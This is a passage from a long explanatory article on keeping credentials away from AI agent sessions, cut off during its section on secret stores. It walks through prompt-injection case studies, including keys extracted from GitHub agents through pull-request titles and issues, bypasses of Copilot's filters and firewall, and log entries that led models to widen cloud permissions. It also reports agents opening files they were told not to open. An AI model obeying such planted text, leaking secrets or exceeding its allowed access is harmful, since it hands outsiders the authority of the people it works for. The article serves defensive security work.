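# Keeping Credentials Away from AI Sessions: Metadata Endpoints, Secret Stores and Short-Lived Identities for Each Tool

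## What is a credential, and where can an AI session reach one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual pattern, in which the system takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes it, may act, and returns a response. Most of the fetching and acting happens in other systems, such as mailboxes, databases and cloud services, which reject callers without a credential. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do, such as a key, a token or a certificate. Programs have carried credentials for decades, but unlike older programs, an agent is steered by text, some of which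 outsiders may have written.

An imaginary manufacturer receives its suppliers' invoices by email. An agent reads each invoice, looks up the matching order in a database and drafts a payment in the accounting system, where a clerk approves or rejects it. The agent needs permission to read the mailbox, read orders and create draft payments. It does not need to approve payments, change a supplier's bank details or open accounts for new users, but a hurried developer could easily give it a credential that allows all of these.

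### Authentication, authorisation and the common credentials

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), describe a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The guard needs to check both who the visitor is and whether that visitor may enter, and a visitor can pass one check and fail the other.

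Web services report the two failures with different codes. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies code 401 for an expired or otherwise invalid token, and code 403 for a valid token that lacks the privileges a request needs. The invoice agent gets a 401 on its first request of the morning if its token expired overnight, and a 403 if it tries to approve a payment with a token that covers only drafts.

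(Usage varies. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity keeps "credential" for a record that binds an identity to something its owner controls, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The broader sense suits agents better, because many of the tokens they use establish what the caller may do and carry little information about who the caller is.)

An API key is a long string that a service issues to a program to use whenever it calls the service's programming interface (API). Keys tend to stay valid for a long time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, classes the access keys it issues to users as long-term credentials that do not expire. An API key is also a secret, meaning a credential that works for anyone who knows its value.

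A bearer token is a secret too. Jones and Hardt define it as a token that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without further proof. It usually differs from an API key in that an authorisation server issues it for a stated duration and with a scope, the list of actions it permits. The sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds, and during that hour the receiving server cannot tell the rightful holder from a thief.

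Cloud providers add a third arrangement, the role. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity with permissions but no password or long-term key of its own. One policy lists who may assume the role, and another lists what the role may do. A program that assumes the role receives temporary credentials, which expire after a set period but are still secrets until then. If a company attaches a role to the machine or service that runs an agent, that role is the agent's execution role, and the agent's software can call the cloud without a stored key.

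"Admin token" has no agreed definition, but a better test than breadth is whether the token lets its holder change who has access. A token that can read every table in the orders database but change nothing is broad, yet it fails this test. Saltzer and Schroeder note that to find out whether a certain O'Hara could get at a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make such changes, and so on. An admin token passes the later checks because its scope includes creating accounts, issuing further credentials or widening permissions. Its holder can therefore gain access beyond what the token currently permits.

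### One tool call, step by step

A session is one run of an agent, and it has three parts. The model context is the text the model works from: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents and results that have come in. The execution environment is the machine or container where the agent's code runs, often including code the model has just written. The tools are the operations the model can request, such as a database lookup. The harness, a loop of ordinary code around the model, passes requests out and results back.

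Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request for other code to execute and never runs anything itself. The invoice agent looks up an order as follows.

1. The supplier's email is in the model context, next to the company's instructions and a description of each tool. The model emits a request that names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number.
2. The harness extracts the name and the number and passes them to the tool's code.
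3. The tool connects to the database and presents a credential. The order number came from the model, but the credential came from the tool's own configuration.
4. The database authenticates the caller, checks that this account may read orders, and returns the record.
5. The harness adds the record to the conversation. The model reads it and chooses the next step, which here is to draft a payment.

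The credential appears only at step 3. According to Anthropic, the model receives the tool's description and result but never its code, so a well-built agent can keep the database password out of the model's context.

That nearly solves the problem for an agent that can only use a few fixed tools, but many agents can also run code, and for them it matters where step 3 takes place. Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that one of MCP's two standard connections runs the server as a process on the local machine. For local servers, the MCP specification recommends taking credentials from the environment, and WorkOS (2026) gives the same rule in its account of the revision current in September 2026. If the agent can run commands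 on that machine under the same user account as the server, those commands can often read the credentials too.

Anthropic at first ran everything in its hosted agent service in one container. Code that its model Claude generated ran beside the credentials, so an attacker "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment", as *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the generated code couldn't reach them.

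### Seven places to meet a credential

Credentials also spread. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how a key that somebody pastes into a chat once can end up in the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. A session may come across a credential in any of these places:

- The prompt, if a user pastes a key into the chat or a developer writes one into the standing instructions.
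- Environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts and that its code can read.
- Files, among them configuration files, the saved logins of command-line tools, and source code in which somebody left a key.
- Logs, which may record a token along with the request that carried it; Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses largely for this reason.
- A secret store, a service that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to authorised callers, of which the session may be one.
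- A metadata endpoint, an address inside a cloud machine that gives programs running there information and temporary credentials; on Amazon's machines, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, those credentials are available to every application on the machine.
- A tool server, which holds the credential for the system behind it and acts on the session's requests.

Some credentials are easier for a session to reach than others. A key in the prompt is visible to the model from the start. Reading environment variables, files and logs takes a command or a file-reading tool, and reaching the metadata endpoint takes a network request from inside the machine. A secret store releases a value only if somebody has authorised the session or the machine it runs on. A tool server on a separate machine may never release the credential, but the session can still use it through the server.

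### Prompt injection, least privilege and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does so. The candidate could only send in a document, and a supplier who emails an invoice has the same access.

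Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, but David C argues that this solution may never work for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, not an access token) from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice. Training and careful labelling of outside text can make an attack less likely to work, but they do not create that boundary.

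If an agent may sometimes follow the wrong instructions, it makes sense to limit what it can do. Long before language models, Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege and wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue that fewer privileges mean less damage from an accident or error, and fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while only the boarding agent can print the full passenger list. The airline may want this restriction so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

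The principle of least privilege assumes that somebody can list the necessary privileges in advance. That is easy for the invoice agent, which needs only three, but not for a general assistant that might book travel in the morning and repair software after lunch. Booth and colleagues put an open question to the public about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable.

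Narrow permissions also don't prevent a subtler failure. *The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the debugging output file. The operating system found that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

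Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its operators and its user, which it could not keep apart. Each line of its code had been correct when written. He rejects the obvious fixes. A ban on output to the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a ban on the billing file by name would need updating for every new sensitive file. Tymshare let programs declare which of their two authorities they were using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise its use. A customer must give the compiler a capability for the file where the output should go, so a customer with no right to the billing records cannot direct output there.

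David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle give each the right authority. The invoice agent's model has no such separation. It uses the company's instructions and the supplier's text in the same prediction, and any request it produces goes to tools that act with the company's authority.

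### Possessing a credential and causing its use

The Tymshare customer caused a program to use its permission to write to the billing file, without having that permission or stealing a password. Being able to cause a credential's use is different from possessing it, so a defence against one may do little to prevent the other.

If the database accepts connections from outside, an attacker who learns the password of the invoice agent's database account can log in from another machine at any hour until somebody changes the password. The attacker can run every query the account permits, including many that the order-lookup tool would never send, and none of this appears in the agent's own logs. If the attacker can only influence the agent through the text of an invoice, they are limited to what the tool accepts while the session runs, and the tool's code can refuse or record each request.

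Engineers can let an agent use a credential without possessing it. In Anthropic's service, setup code uses an access token to copy a source code repository into the container and configures the connection back to the original. The agent can then use Git, the standard version-control program, to fetch changes from that repository and send changes to it without handling the token.

How much this helps depends on what the tool still lets the session do. A tool that accepts an order number and returns one order exposes little, but one that accepts any database query gives the session nearly everything the password would, at least until the session ends. Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an operation that is authorised but destructive. If a forged invoice leads the agent to draft a payment to the wrong bank account, the accounting system receives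 a valid credential and a permitted request, so the clerk's review of the draft is the only remaining check.

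## Why should a session that reads outside documents hold no secrets or admin tokens?

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders write some of what the session reads.
2. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. The session can act with whatever authority its tools and credentials give it.
4. So an outsider who writes a document may gain that authority.

The conclusion uses "may" because most injection attempts will probably fail. How much a company should worry depends on who can get text in front of the model, how often injected instructions work, and what the session can do when they succeed.

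### Who writes what a session reads

Suppliers write the invoices that the invoice agent reads, so outsiders supply part of its text. Less obviously, outsiders can also supply text to an agent that reads only a company's own records. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and then run commands to repair them. Outsiders have no permission to write to a company's logs, but when an application fails on something a user typed, it usually records the input along with the error. Anyone who can fill in a web form may therefore be able to add text to the logs the agent reads.

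With enough effort, a company can keep outside text away from an agent, but few agents could do their jobs that way. An invoice agent, for example, has to read what suppliers send. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical coding agent that works on internal systems and reads only material whose authorship the company has traced, while people release items that a filter blocks by mistake. The risk from untrusted input doesn't justify keeping credentials from that agent, though it might still misuse them by accident.

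### How often injected instructions succeed

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", agrees with David C about the cause of the weakness. Developers can make a model less likely to obey an outsider's text, so whether it is reliable enough depends on how often it still obeys.

Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic logs, build output and error reports on Amazon's cloud. Some were crude, and others looked like routine repair advice with an invented procedure number. Shah tested each attack five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model, and used ten harmless entries as controls. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Shah counted a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly.

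When the standing instructions invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B copied the planted command in 86.2% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did so in just over half, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When an added instruction told the agent to report findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and every other model's rate was below 2%.

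Sonnet never issued the planted command, but in 31 of its 160 trials it issued some other dangerous command. It never did so on the harmless entries, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands of some kind in 15.6% of attack trials, but also in 18% of trials with harmless logs, which suggests general overeagerness. Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command but still issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

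Google's commercial injection filter caught none of the 32 attacks and Microsoft's caught one, although both flagged the same text when Shah presented it outside a log.

Shah's rates are probably too high for a well-built product, because the test agents could submit any command and several of the models were already old in April 2026. But Shah wrote the attacks by hand and did not tailor them to each model, whereas a determined attacker would.

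The best figures for newer models come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a model. Anthropic publishes injection rates by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5, released in June. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

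| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
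| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection. Fable 5's attack success rate in coding is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a model of the same class, achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. One could object that the problem will soon be too small to justify rebuilding anything.

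But Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, gave way in most cases when it operated a graphical interface, even with safeguards on. A company that reads "0%" in a system card therefore has to check whether its own agent works under similar constraints.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, presumably because some targets in the benchmark are much harder than others, but that is still far above 4.7%. Fable 5's 0.41% could mean two things. If it is the chance per attempt, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200, or about 56%, and probably less in practice because targets differ. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, then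 0.41% is already the total. A dishonest supplier can send 200 invoices at almost no cost, so the two readings describe very different risks.

Willison writes that stopping 95% of attacks, as some filters claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. This seems right when a single successful attack can take everything. An attack success rate of 0.41% may be tolerable for an agent whose worst act is a bad draft that a clerk will read, but it is hard to accept for an agent that can create new administrators. A company can use both better models, which make successful attacks rarer, and more limited credentials, which reduce the damage from each one.

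### How researchers took keys from three GitHub agents

GitHub stores the source code of software projects, and its Actions service runs automated jobs when something happens in a project. On a public project, a stranger can open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Anthropic, Google and GitHub each offer an AI agent that reads issues and pull requests.

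*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that text from a stranger could make all three agents reveal credentials. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, first found the flaw in Anthropic's agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to extend the work to the other two.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Its code inserted the pull request's title into the model's prompt, placed no limit on the tools the model could use, and passed every environment variable to the process that ran the model. Those variables included the project's Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent looked up the credentials and listed them as a security finding. The job then posted its findings under the pull request, where Guan could read them.

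Google's Gemini CLI Action helps projects handle issues. Text injected into an issue and its comments overrode the model's safety instructions, and the agent posted the project's Gemini API key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code to resolve issues, was better defended. GitHub had added a filter that removed sensitive environment variables, a scanner that checked outgoing code for secrets, and a firewall that limited network connections. Guan got past all three and obtained four credentials. The filter removed the variables only from the process that ran the agent's commands. The parent process and an MCP server on the same machine still held the full set, and the agent's commands could read it there. The scanner recognized tokens only in their usual form, so it missed them in another. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent sends its code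 there, so the stolen tokens left in an ordinary pull request.

The attacks had preconditions. Somebody on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, although GitHub's page did not show that person the malicious part. GitHub also withholds secrets by default from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project. Guan says some projects override this default but does not estimate how many.

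Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also take more sensitive data such as GitHub tokens. After Guan confirmed it could, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward. It also blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the agent "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends that a maintainer approve every outside contribution before the agent runs.

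Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, added protective instructions to the model's prompt. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue it could not reproduce. It reopened the case when Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, then paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to reduce.

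Lyons (2026) found in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number for a vulnerability. Guan objected that some users had pinned their installations to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger.

Anthropic's and Google's fixes made particular attacks harder but left the agents with the same combination of outside text, powerful tools and readable keys. Guan, who had not attempted a full attack on the fixed version of Anthropic's agent, told SecurityWeek that the method should still work on it in principle. Later research supports that judgement. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes work presented at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, in which researchers used a GitHub issue to take GitHub and Anthropic credentials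 from Claude Code in Anthropic's own repository. Anthropic issued several patches and this time assigned a CVE.

The GitHub cases also show that a session can have more authority than its developers intended. A security reviewer needs to read code and post a comment, but Anthropic's reviewer could also run general commands on a machine that held keys. The attacker gained all of that access.

### What an admin token adds

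An attacker can do serious damage through a session without learning any secret. *GitLost* (Levi) describes an attack by the firm Noma Security on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a newer service for running agents in projects. Someone with no credentials posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent fetched data from the organisation's private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had read access across the whole organisation and posted the data as a public comment. It also reports that nobody has confirmed a real attack of this kind. No token leaked, but the agent had permission to read far more than its work on a public repository required.

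Read access exposes only existing data, but an admin token also lets its holder change who has access, which makes a successful injection much harder to undo. If a forged invoice takes control of the invoice agent and the agent has only the three permissions it needs, it can draft a payment to the wrong account, which the clerk may catch. With a token that covers all ordinary work in the accounting system, it can also approve the payment. With an admin token, it can create a user account for the attacker.

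The attacker then has their own login and no longer depends on the agent, the wording of an invoice or the length of a session. If the company stops the agent and cancels its token, the new account keeps working until somebody finds it. By then, the attacker may also have created a second account, issued fresh keys or turned off the logging that would reveal both. One success in 200 attempts is enough for this, so a low injection rate offers little protection when an agent holds an admin token.

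Shah's tests included attacks of this type, in which log entries presented attaching wider permissions to a cloud role as a routine repair. Mistral's model Devstral 2 issued such a command word for word in all five trials, and its output cited the logs as documenting the solution. If the agent's role had lacked the power to change permissions, the cloud would have refused the request, however convincing the log entry was. As Shah notes, an attacker cannot widen permissions through a debugging agent that can only read logs and describe resources.

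### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison warns developers against building any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, because an attacker's text can tell the agent to collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, reads no text from the attacker, or cannot send the data out.

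Willison doubts that developers can easily stop an agent from communicating with the outside. An agent that can load an image or offer the user a link to click can pass data to an attacker. Copilot's firewall, for example, blocked unfamiliar addresses, but the tokens left through GitHub.

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 and credits Willison's trifecta as one of its inspirations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

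- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" covers any lasting effect, such as a payment, a deleted file or a new account. Its inclusion in Meta's rule is the main difference from Willison's, because Willison is concerned with stolen data and Meta also with harmful actions. The invoice agent reads suppliers' text and private orders, but if it cannot send anything outside the company, it avoids the lethal trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties because it creates payments in the accounting system.

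Meta accepts an agent with all three properties only if it is supervised, through human approval or another reliable check, and the clerk who reviews each draft provides that supervision. Willison is stricter, and advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the trifecta altogether, because no vendor can protect a combination it did not design. Meta concedes that human approval can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

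Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. An agent might browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access after losing its ability to communicate. It can't switch back, because any malicious text from the web is still in the model's context.

Meta's rule holds only if "sensitive systems" includes every system where a change would matter. Meta says that injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without sensitive data or systems, even if that agent reads outside text and can change things. But an agent that holds no private data and can edit a company's public website could still publish something seriously damaging.

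Neither rule mentions credentials by name, but a secret the agent can read counts as private data under both. On a public GitHub project, anyone can read the code, issues and proposed changes, so the keys in the environment may be the only private data the agent can reach. In that case, the developers completed the trifecta by putting the keys there.

### Can an agent do useful work without secrets?

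According to Guan, an agent's job requires it both to hold secrets and to read untrusted text, and these requirements directly conflict. This would mean that an agent without credentials is safe but can't do its job.

The job usually requires an action, though, and the session can request one without holding the secret that authorises it. The invoice agent does this when it looks up an order. A credential broker makes this possible for many services at once. It is a trusted component outside the session that authenticates requests on the agent's behalf.

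This answers only part of the objection, because a session that can cause a credential to be used can still cause it to be misused. The authority behind each tool therefore has to be narrow too. In many cases the agent loses little by this. Guan points out that an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can write to the repository, and recommends listing the tools and secrets an agent may have, since a list of forbidden ones is never complete. Anthropic blocked one command, for example, and Guan notes that another would achieve the same result.

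Even administrative work rarely requires an admin token in the session. Suppose a company wants an agent to set up accounts for new employees from forms they send in. A tool could accept a name and start date, check them against the payroll records, and create an ordinary account with fixed permissions. Only the tool needs the power to create accounts. Since the session can only request a standard one, a form with hidden instructions could at worst produce an ordinary account for somebody already on the payroll.

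Some jobs are hard to do this way. An agent that repairs production systems may need to make changes that nobody listed in advance, and it has to read logs that contain outsiders' text. Developers can sometimes split such work between one session that reads and another that acts. Meta prefers human approval, but admits that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background, where constant approval requests would be disruptive or ineffective. Those agents do face the conflict that Guan describes, and the company running them must give them less autonomy or accept some risk.

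## How do secrets leak from sessions, and what does a secret store prevent?

Suppose the invoice agent's order lookup stops working, and a developer pastes the database password into the chat so that the agent can test the connection. Even without an attack, there may be half a dozen copies of the password within hours.

### Where the copies go

The password is now in the model's context. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness normally resends the conversation for each step. If the agent makes forty more calls, the harness sends the password to the company that runs the model forty more times. The harness usually also saves the conversation so that the developer can reopen it later, which leaves the password in the saved history after the session ends.

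Most teams log an agent's tool calls so they can work out why it did something odd. If the password was an input to the connection test, the log entry for that test contains the password. Companies often forward these logs to a central system, where far more employees can read them than should have access to the orders database.

Some agents also save notes for future conversations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports that ChatGPT adds the user's saved memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. An agent with a similar memory might save the database password as a useful fact. The password would then appear in sessions unrelated to invoices, and in some of those the agent may read text written by outsiders.

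The agent may also write a short script to test the connection, with the password typed into the code. If the script goes into the company's repository, the password stays in the version history even after somebody deletes the line. People also collect public code and documents into datasets for training AI models, which spreads any credentials in them further. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 public datasets.

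Error messages can bring a secret back into a conversation that no longer contained it. When a connection fails, some database software includes the full connection address in the error, and that address may contain the password. The harness passes the error to the model, and any password in it starts being copied again.

A secret can leak without anyone pasting it if the agent can read files. In a small test, the blogger Roleke told coding agents never to open the project's configuration files, and some opened them anyway partway through the task. The models were from the GPT-5 generation, and newer ones may well follow such an instruction more reliably, but a file permission would have blocked any model from reading them.

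Once a secret has spread like this, the developer should change the password at the database, which makes every copy useless at once. Searching for the copies is mostly a waste of time.

### Program output that returns to the model

Programmers often check whether a login has worked by having the program print the token it received, and they should delete that line before they publish the code. If they forget, the token usually ends up on a screen or in a log file. When an agent runs the program, the harness adds the output to the conversation, which puts the token in the model context.

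Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens. A skill is a package of plain-language instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, such as managing a calendar or collecting data from websites. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of the 170,226 in their February 2026 snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP.

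A keyword search, followed by an analysis of where the code sent its credentials, left 3,156 candidate skills. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They supplied fake credentials with a marker unique to each skill, so that any leaked value could be traced to its source. Each skill ran three times on its advertised job and three times on material that contained an injected request for the key. Three researchers then checked the 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious against their documentation and found that most were sending a credential where they should.

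The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. In 83 of these the author had built the skill to do harm. One offered weather forecasts and quietly sent the user's credential file to an attacker. The other 437 leaked through carelessness, in four ways:

| Weakness | Typical form | Skills affected, of 437 |
|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Credentials in debugging output, logs or responses | 352 (80.5%) |
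| Hardcoded credentials | Keys written into code, documentation or configuration files | 107 (24.5%) |
| Insecure storage | Passwords passed in command-line arguments or web addresses | 77 (17.6%) |
| Artifact leakage | Keys left in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 (1.1%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some skills had several weaknesses. The 80.5% is also a share of the careless skills only. Measured against the whole sample, information exposure affects about 2% of skills, or one in 48. That is still a lot for anyone who installs many of them. If someone picked twenty at random, the chance of getting at least one would be about a third. (People don't pick at random, of course, and popular skills could be better or worse than the rest.)

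Chen and colleagues also state that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. This seems to conflict with their own classification, in which 237 skills behaved properly on ordinary jobs and leaked when they processed an injected instruction. Perhaps "normal" here means only that the attack needed no special privileges. Whether a leak requires an injected instruction hardly matters for an agent that reads outsiders' text, but a user who gives a skill only trusted material faces a smaller risk than the figure of 466 implies.

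About 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI assistance in their development history, but that figure means little without the same percentage for the other skills. *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year*, by Stocks, reports a better comparison from the security firm GitGuardian, which found that AI-assisted code changes leak secrets at roughly twice the rate of changes by people alone. This doesn't prove that the assistants cause the leaks, since people who rely on them may be less experienced or more rushed. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files.

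After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed the malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But many of the projects had already been copied, and the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. Deleting a key from the code does little unless the developer also cancels it at the service that issued it.

The true rate of leaks may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and could fail to trace a secret copied from one variable to another. The rate may also differ on marketplaces other than SkillsMP.

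### Routers and model providers

The copy sent to the model is the only one so far that has to leave the company, and it often passes through more parties than its owner realises. Many developers reach models through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to several model providers. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router attaches its own account's credential to each request, forwards the request and relays the response. Encryption protects the connection on either side of the router, but the router by design handles the prompt, the response and all tool inputs and outputs as plain text.

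A dishonest operator in this position can copy secrets out of the passing text, or alter the model's response to include a tool call the model never made. The agent then runs the forged call with its user's authority, so secrets on the user's machine are at risk even if none has ever appeared in a prompt.

Liu and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara looked for both kinds of abuse in 428 routers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that 18 of them abused credentials that passed through them, 9 inserted malicious tool calls, and 2 used adaptive evasion. About one router in 24 therefore misused credentials, though the share of requests at risk may differ because traffic is unlikely to be spread evenly over the routers. An honest operator can also run compromised software. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM,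 a widely used routing package, that collected credentials from the machines that installed them.

Model providers can leak secrets too. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026) describes an experiment for the security firm Dragos in which his team sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake secrets. The experiment ran from July to November, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). Each secret was an access key for an empty Amazon account, a password for a remote login, a unique web address or a reference to a private code repository. The team put each one in a single prompt to a single provider and never used it again. They also controlled the systems where the secrets could be tried, so any attempt to use one showed which provider's chain had leaked it.

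Moore found breaches at three providers, and Faisal adds that the providers did not know about them. Resellers had also logged prompts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some of the stolen secrets came from prompts sent with Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should keep no record of the text. OpenRouter, a large router service, has since removed three providers.

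If somebody uses one of the secrets, that is strong evidence of a leak, because no innocent person would have a password that existed in only one prompt. An unused secret is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since a thief may copy it and never try it, or may recognise it as a fake. Three breaches is therefore a minimum. A password in the invoice agent's prompt depends on the security of every company between the harness and the model, and the agent's owner may not know how many there are.

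### METR's stolen key

In March 2026 a thief obtained a key by asking an agent for it. In August, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the theft.

One of its researchers was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon's cloud and managed them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, but behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote it from instructions in ordinary language. A flaw in the code silently switched the login off, and for several days anybody could use the dashboard.

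METR suspects that the thief searched lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI agents. The thief then told an agent to reveal the API key it used to call its model, and got the key. The dashboard accepted the instruction directly, so the thief didn't need to hide it in a document. The thief also added their own login key to the machine so they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used the stolen API key for about $600,000 worth of model usage.

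Nobody at METR noticed for some time. Its evaluations consume huge amounts of model output, and its staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard did not show all staff the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. The provider had given METR free credits, so no alarming bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that type of key.

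When staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They shut the machine down, withdrew the researcher's access and replaced every credential on it. METR and an outside security firm found no compromise beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, introduced security reviews for public applications, added spending alerts where it can and made its credentials expire sooner.

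The damage could have been much worse. The key worked only for models that the public can already use. METR also holds keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, but it keeps those behind separate barriers. This researcher had no access to them, so they were not on the machine for the agent to reveal.

### What a secret store does

Security engineers usually recommend keeping keys in a secret store, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, instead of leaving them in files and settings, as in METR's case. A typical store combines four functions.

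A secret store encrypts secrets on disk. Often each secret has its own data key, and a master key, kept in separate hardware or a separate service, encrypts the data keys. Somebody who steals a backup of the store gets only unreadable text. But the store decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, so encryption doesn't stop a caller from misusing that permission.

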